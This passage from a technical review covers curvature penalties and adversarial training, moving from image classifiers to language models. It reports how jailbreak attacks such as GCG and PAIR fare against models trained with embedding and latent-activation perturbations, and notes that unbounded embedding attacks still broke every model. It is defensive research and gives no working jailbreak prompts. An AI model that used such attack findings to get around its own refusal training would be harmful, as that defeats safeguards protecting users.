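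Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so minimising the loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back. The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four did with them, although only one run triggered a reset. Each run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 for the best methods with fewer passes and about two for PGD.

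The same measurements also support the curvature explanation. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, so the single-step approximation deteriorated first. Weight drift can explain why training does not correct this deterioration, and input curvature can explain why the drift is so harmful.

#### Concentrated gradients

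Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, start from the observation that the collapse is common in ℓ∞ training and rare in ℓ2 training. They blame gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient, so its perturbation can point far away from a concentrated gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is

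$$\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

which is 1 if all entries of g have the same size and only 0.018 on CIFAR-10 if a single entry is non-zero. Their method adapts the norm of the training attack to how concentrated the gradient is.

Perturbation length could explain the contrast between the norms equally well. The stable ℓ2 training used a budget of 32/255, or about 0.13, while a full ℓ∞ perturbation at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The second-order term can be about 190 times larger for the longer perturbation. Mehouachi and Jabari also give curvature a role. They describe the best ℓ2 attack as the end point of repeated gradient steps, and show that these steps converge if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1. CURE lowers the numerator of this ratio, and GradAlign makes the first step a better approximation to the end point.

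The guarantee is too strict for networks like those of Srinivas and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, their average ratio of Hessian norm to gradient norm makes the expression about 54 for the ordinary network and 13 for the adversarially trained one. The ratio may still be a useful measure of how far a single step can be trusted.

### A penalty without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026) returns to the original aim of training without an attack. Its penalty needs no double backpropagation and takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. This reduces the computation for training by a factor of 8.7 compared with 40-step PGD, though single-step training would need even less.

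The directions the method extracts from the activation pattern capture much of what an attacker uses. On MNIST, removing them from adversarial perturbations lowered the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. This supports the idea that a network's local linear behaviour determines its response to very small perturbations, but it does not extend to larger perturbation budgets, where the method fell behind multi-step training.

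## Curvature penalties in language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so the loss has no derivative with respect to them. However, the network first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, and the loss does have derivatives with respect to those numbers and to the activations that each layer passes to the next. An input Hessian therefore exists, but it describes changes to embeddings or activations, not to text.

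### Small changes to embeddings and large changes to text

Much of the argument for images carries over to embeddings. The Taylor expansion, the bounds on the distance to an adversarial example and the link between slope and curvature under cross-entropy don't depend on what the input represents. The weakness that made SOAR fail carries over too, since a very confident language model also has a flat loss around its input.

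A small perturbation budget does not cover token substitution, which moves a token's embedding all the way to another token's embedding. If the two embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, the distance between them is 1.41. A penalty that keeps the loss flat within a radius of 0.1 guarantees nothing at that distance, and under a quadratic model the second-order term is 200 times larger at 1.41 than at 0.1. An attacker can also add tokens or rewrite the whole prompt, and perturbations of the original embeddings do not describe these changes. Most points near an embedding correspond to no token, so the penalty also guards against inputs that no text can produce.

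### JacHess

Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, introduced JacHess, which penalises the first and second derivatives of a model's internal representations with respect to the embeddings. For a model with K layers, the penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\beta_1^{(k)}\,\|J^{(k)}\|_F+\beta_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\Big)$$

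Here J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of layer k's output. Each of the output's hundreds or thousands of entries has its own Hessian, so JacHess samples a small random set D⁽ᵏ⁾ of entries and estimates the norms from random projections, as in the earlier penalties for images.

The penalty does not include the loss, so it needs no labels. In the version that worked best, training alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled text and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled examples. The layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning get the largest weights in the penalty. Reversing this rule lowered Llama 2's average score to 81.9, below the 86.8 it reached with no penalty.

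Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They tested the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark whose tasks include judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. JacHess raised the average score by 2 to 4.5 points. The next table shows results for different numbers of output entries whose Hessians are included in the penalty.

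| Model | No penalty | Jacobian only | 10 entries | 50 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 84.9 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 88.0 |

Most of the gain in accuracy on unaltered text came from the Hessian term. Lowering curvature alone added little in the image experiments, but those experiments measured robustness.

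Training Llama 2 took 3.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning when there were as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones. These experiments usually used a tenth as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones, which is estimated to take 1.22 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

#### Noise and missing tokens

Jukić and Šnajder tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to Llama 2's embeddings and by replacing between 5% and 20% of tokens with a placeholder for unknown words. The JacHess model continued to outperform the ordinary one as the Gaussian noise increased. The table compares average scores on intact text and on text with 20% of tokens replaced.

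| Model | Ordinary, intact | Ordinary, 20% replaced | JacHess, intact | JacHess, 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 78.6 | 89.5 | 82.9 |

Models trained with the JacHess penalty scored higher throughout, but much of their lead already existed on intact text. The replacements lowered the small OPT model's score by 3.5 points with the penalty and 8.1 without it, and Llama 2's by 6.6 with it and 8.2 without. The large OPT model lost 5.7 points either way.

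Neither test used an optimised attack. Robustness to random changes is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate ones, since random noise rarely fools even an undefended image classifier. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on JacHess, credits the method with "resilience to adversarial inputs", but the robustness it describes is again to embedding perturbations, token corruption and changes of domain. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) also lacks a test against an optimised attack. Its stability penalty made a language model more robust to random embedding noise and to a shift of all embeddings in one random direction.

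### A curvature penalty against synonym attacks

Words with similar meanings often have similar embeddings, so swapping synonyms is the text attack that most resembles a small perturbation of an image. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, tested a second-order penalty against such attacks on small text classifiers. They use limits that hold for every input, not derivatives at one point. If M_j limits the first derivative of an output F with respect to input j, and T_jk limits the second derivative with respect to inputs j and k, then

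$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Training penalises the sums of both sets of limits. Unlike SOAR's penalty, these limits cannot vanish just because the model is confident at x.

On IMDB film reviews, a recurrent network trained with the curvature penalty had 88.4% clean accuracy, against 89.1% with ordinary training. Under one synonym attack it kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a first-order penalty and 74.2% for the better of two adversarial training methods. On Yahoo questions, a convolutional network reached 88.6% under the same attack, 22 points more than with the first-order penalty, but its clean accuracy fell from 72.6% to 63.3%.

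The second-order penalty's accuracy under attack, 88.6%, can exceed its clean accuracy because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly. Over all texts, the figure would be about 56%. Every competing defence has a lower accuracy under attack than on clean text, which is consistent with figures that cover all texts. If the first-order penalty's 66.2% covers all texts, it is the better result. If it also covers only correctly classified texts, the second-order penalty is better, by 56% to 48% over all texts.

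The convolutional network also can't separate the effect of curvature from that of slope, because its curvature limit T_jk is 0.77 times the product of the largest filter weights on inputs j and k, and those weights limit the slope too. The recurrent network is a better test of the second-order term, but the method still covers only substitutions that keep the text's length, and the three attacks in the experiments sample possible substitutions without proving that no other would succeed.

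### Adversarial training on embeddings

The main concern for chatbots is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. Adversarial training on jailbreak text takes a great deal of compute because the attack must search over combinations of tokens. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the embeddings of harmful requests, using ten gradient steps. They then train the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that perturbation. One version, CAT, also trains on harmless conversations to keep the model useful. Another, CAPO, instead penalises departures from the original model's preferences.

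The next table shows how often GCG, a standard automated jailbreak attack, succeeded before and after CAT. MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25% | 5% | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
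| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 5% | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Training on small embedding perturbations thus protected the models against attacks made of real text. This is surprising because the perturbations used to train the 7-billion-parameter models were limited to 5% to 7.5% of an average embedding's length, far too little to turn one typical token into another. However, PAIR, an attack that works on whole prompts, still succeeded against Mistral 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. Each percentage comes from only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little.

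The embedding attack was essential to the result. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without the embedding perturbation, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that embedding attacks with no limit on perturbation size still broke every model. This suggests that gradient masking does not explain the robustness, but it also means that the training offers little protection when an attacker can set a model's embeddings freely.

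#### Why small perturbations might help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The bound contains the factor

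$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

where ε is the embedding budget in training, the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches different directions) and σ_min is the smallest of them. With a fixed embedding matrix, a larger budget lowers this factor. But training changes the matrix as well, and a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error. The simplified model also has no nonlinear layers and answers no harmful requests, so the step to real chatbots is an analogy.

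Based on the theory, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, not on the curvature of the loss. The penalty raised Vicuna 7B's win rate against an older reference model from 36.7% to 65.1%, but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 45.7% to 29.7%.

### Adversarial training on internal activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb activations inside the network, reasoning that deeper layers represent more abstract features. They attack four evenly spaced layers together, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and perturb the embeddings as well.

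GCG attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B, 3.9% after training on refusals alone and 0.9% with the perturbations added. The corresponding rates for PAIR were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The team could still jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

### How much computation a penalty could save

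Replacing the attack with a curvature penalty made sense for images because the attack took up most of the training compute. For language models, moving the attack from text to embeddings has already removed most of that compute. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, an earlier method that attacks the text itself, and 234,000 for CAT. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their method takes nine times as much compute as refusal training alone, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method.

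CAT trains mostly on harmless conversations, which it does not attack, so its ten-step attack accounts for only 160 of the 300 passes in each update. Even if a curvature penalty took no computation, replacing the attack with it would save only about half of the passes. Using a single attack step would cut the total to 156. In a test of CAPO on Gemma, a single step lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, but GCG was the only attack tested.

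The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem than the computation. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT took about 15 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it lowered Mistral's win rate against the reference model from 91.0% to 15.8%, and Qwen2.5's from 91.1% to 77.1%. A curvature penalty would be more attractive if it preserved more usefulness at the same robustness, but nobody seems to have tested this.

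### Penalising only the adversarial directions

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, propose a way to preserve more of a model's ability. They argue that a limit on sensitivity in every direction also suppresses useful responses, so their penalty acts only along the directions an attack follows. If a gradient attack takes K steps, reaches the perturbation δ_t and moves on in direction u_t, the penalty is

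$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\|J(s+\delta_t)\,u_t\|^2$$

Here, s is the state of the environment that an AI agent observes, and J contains the derivatives of the agent's action with respect to s. The perturbation represents a shock to the environment, such as a sudden rise in demand from other agents, rather than a jailbreak prompt.

The first of the paper's two main results is that every model that meets a limit on sensitivity in all directions also meets the same limit along the attack's path, so the best model under the directional limit has an ordinary loss at least as low as the best model under the overall limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a model amplifies changes to its first input by 1 and changes to its second by 10. It breaks the overall limit but meets the directional one if the attack changes only the first input. The theorem does not show that this model is as robust as one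 that meets the overall limit, and a different attack could use the second input.

The second result bounds curvature along the attack's path by Λa² + C, where a is the limit on amplification and Λ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the action. If the attack's step size is at most the inverse of this bound, each step that stays inside the budget raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. The term Λa² corresponds to the Gauss-Newton part of the input Hessian described earlier, which the penalty controls. C corresponds to the other part, the network's own curvature, and is bounded by assumption.

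Mumcu and Yilmaz report no experiments. Their method still runs the attack during training and adds a penalty, so it would supplement adversarial training rather than replace it. They expect difficulties with large language models. Differentiating through the attack takes a lot of memory, and the usual low-rank fine-tuning may leave too little freedom to reduce sensitivity in the directions that matter.

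### No test against jailbreaks

There seems to be no published test of an input-Hessian penalty against jailbreaks as of 2026. Some similarly named work concerns something else. For example, Bach et al. (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use second-order optimisation of the weights to restore safety after fine-tuning.

A useful test would need adaptive attacks on real text as well as attacks on embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method, MixAT, that improved on embedding-space training by adding some text attacks, which suggests that embedding perturbations alone leave gaps. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) reports a regulariser that does not penalise curvature but lowered attack success in seven of eight comparisons. Its results show that such gaps can affect the choice of settings. The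 team chose the settings using embedding attacks, and on Llama 3 one of the defences became weaker against an adaptive attack that the team had not used to choose them.
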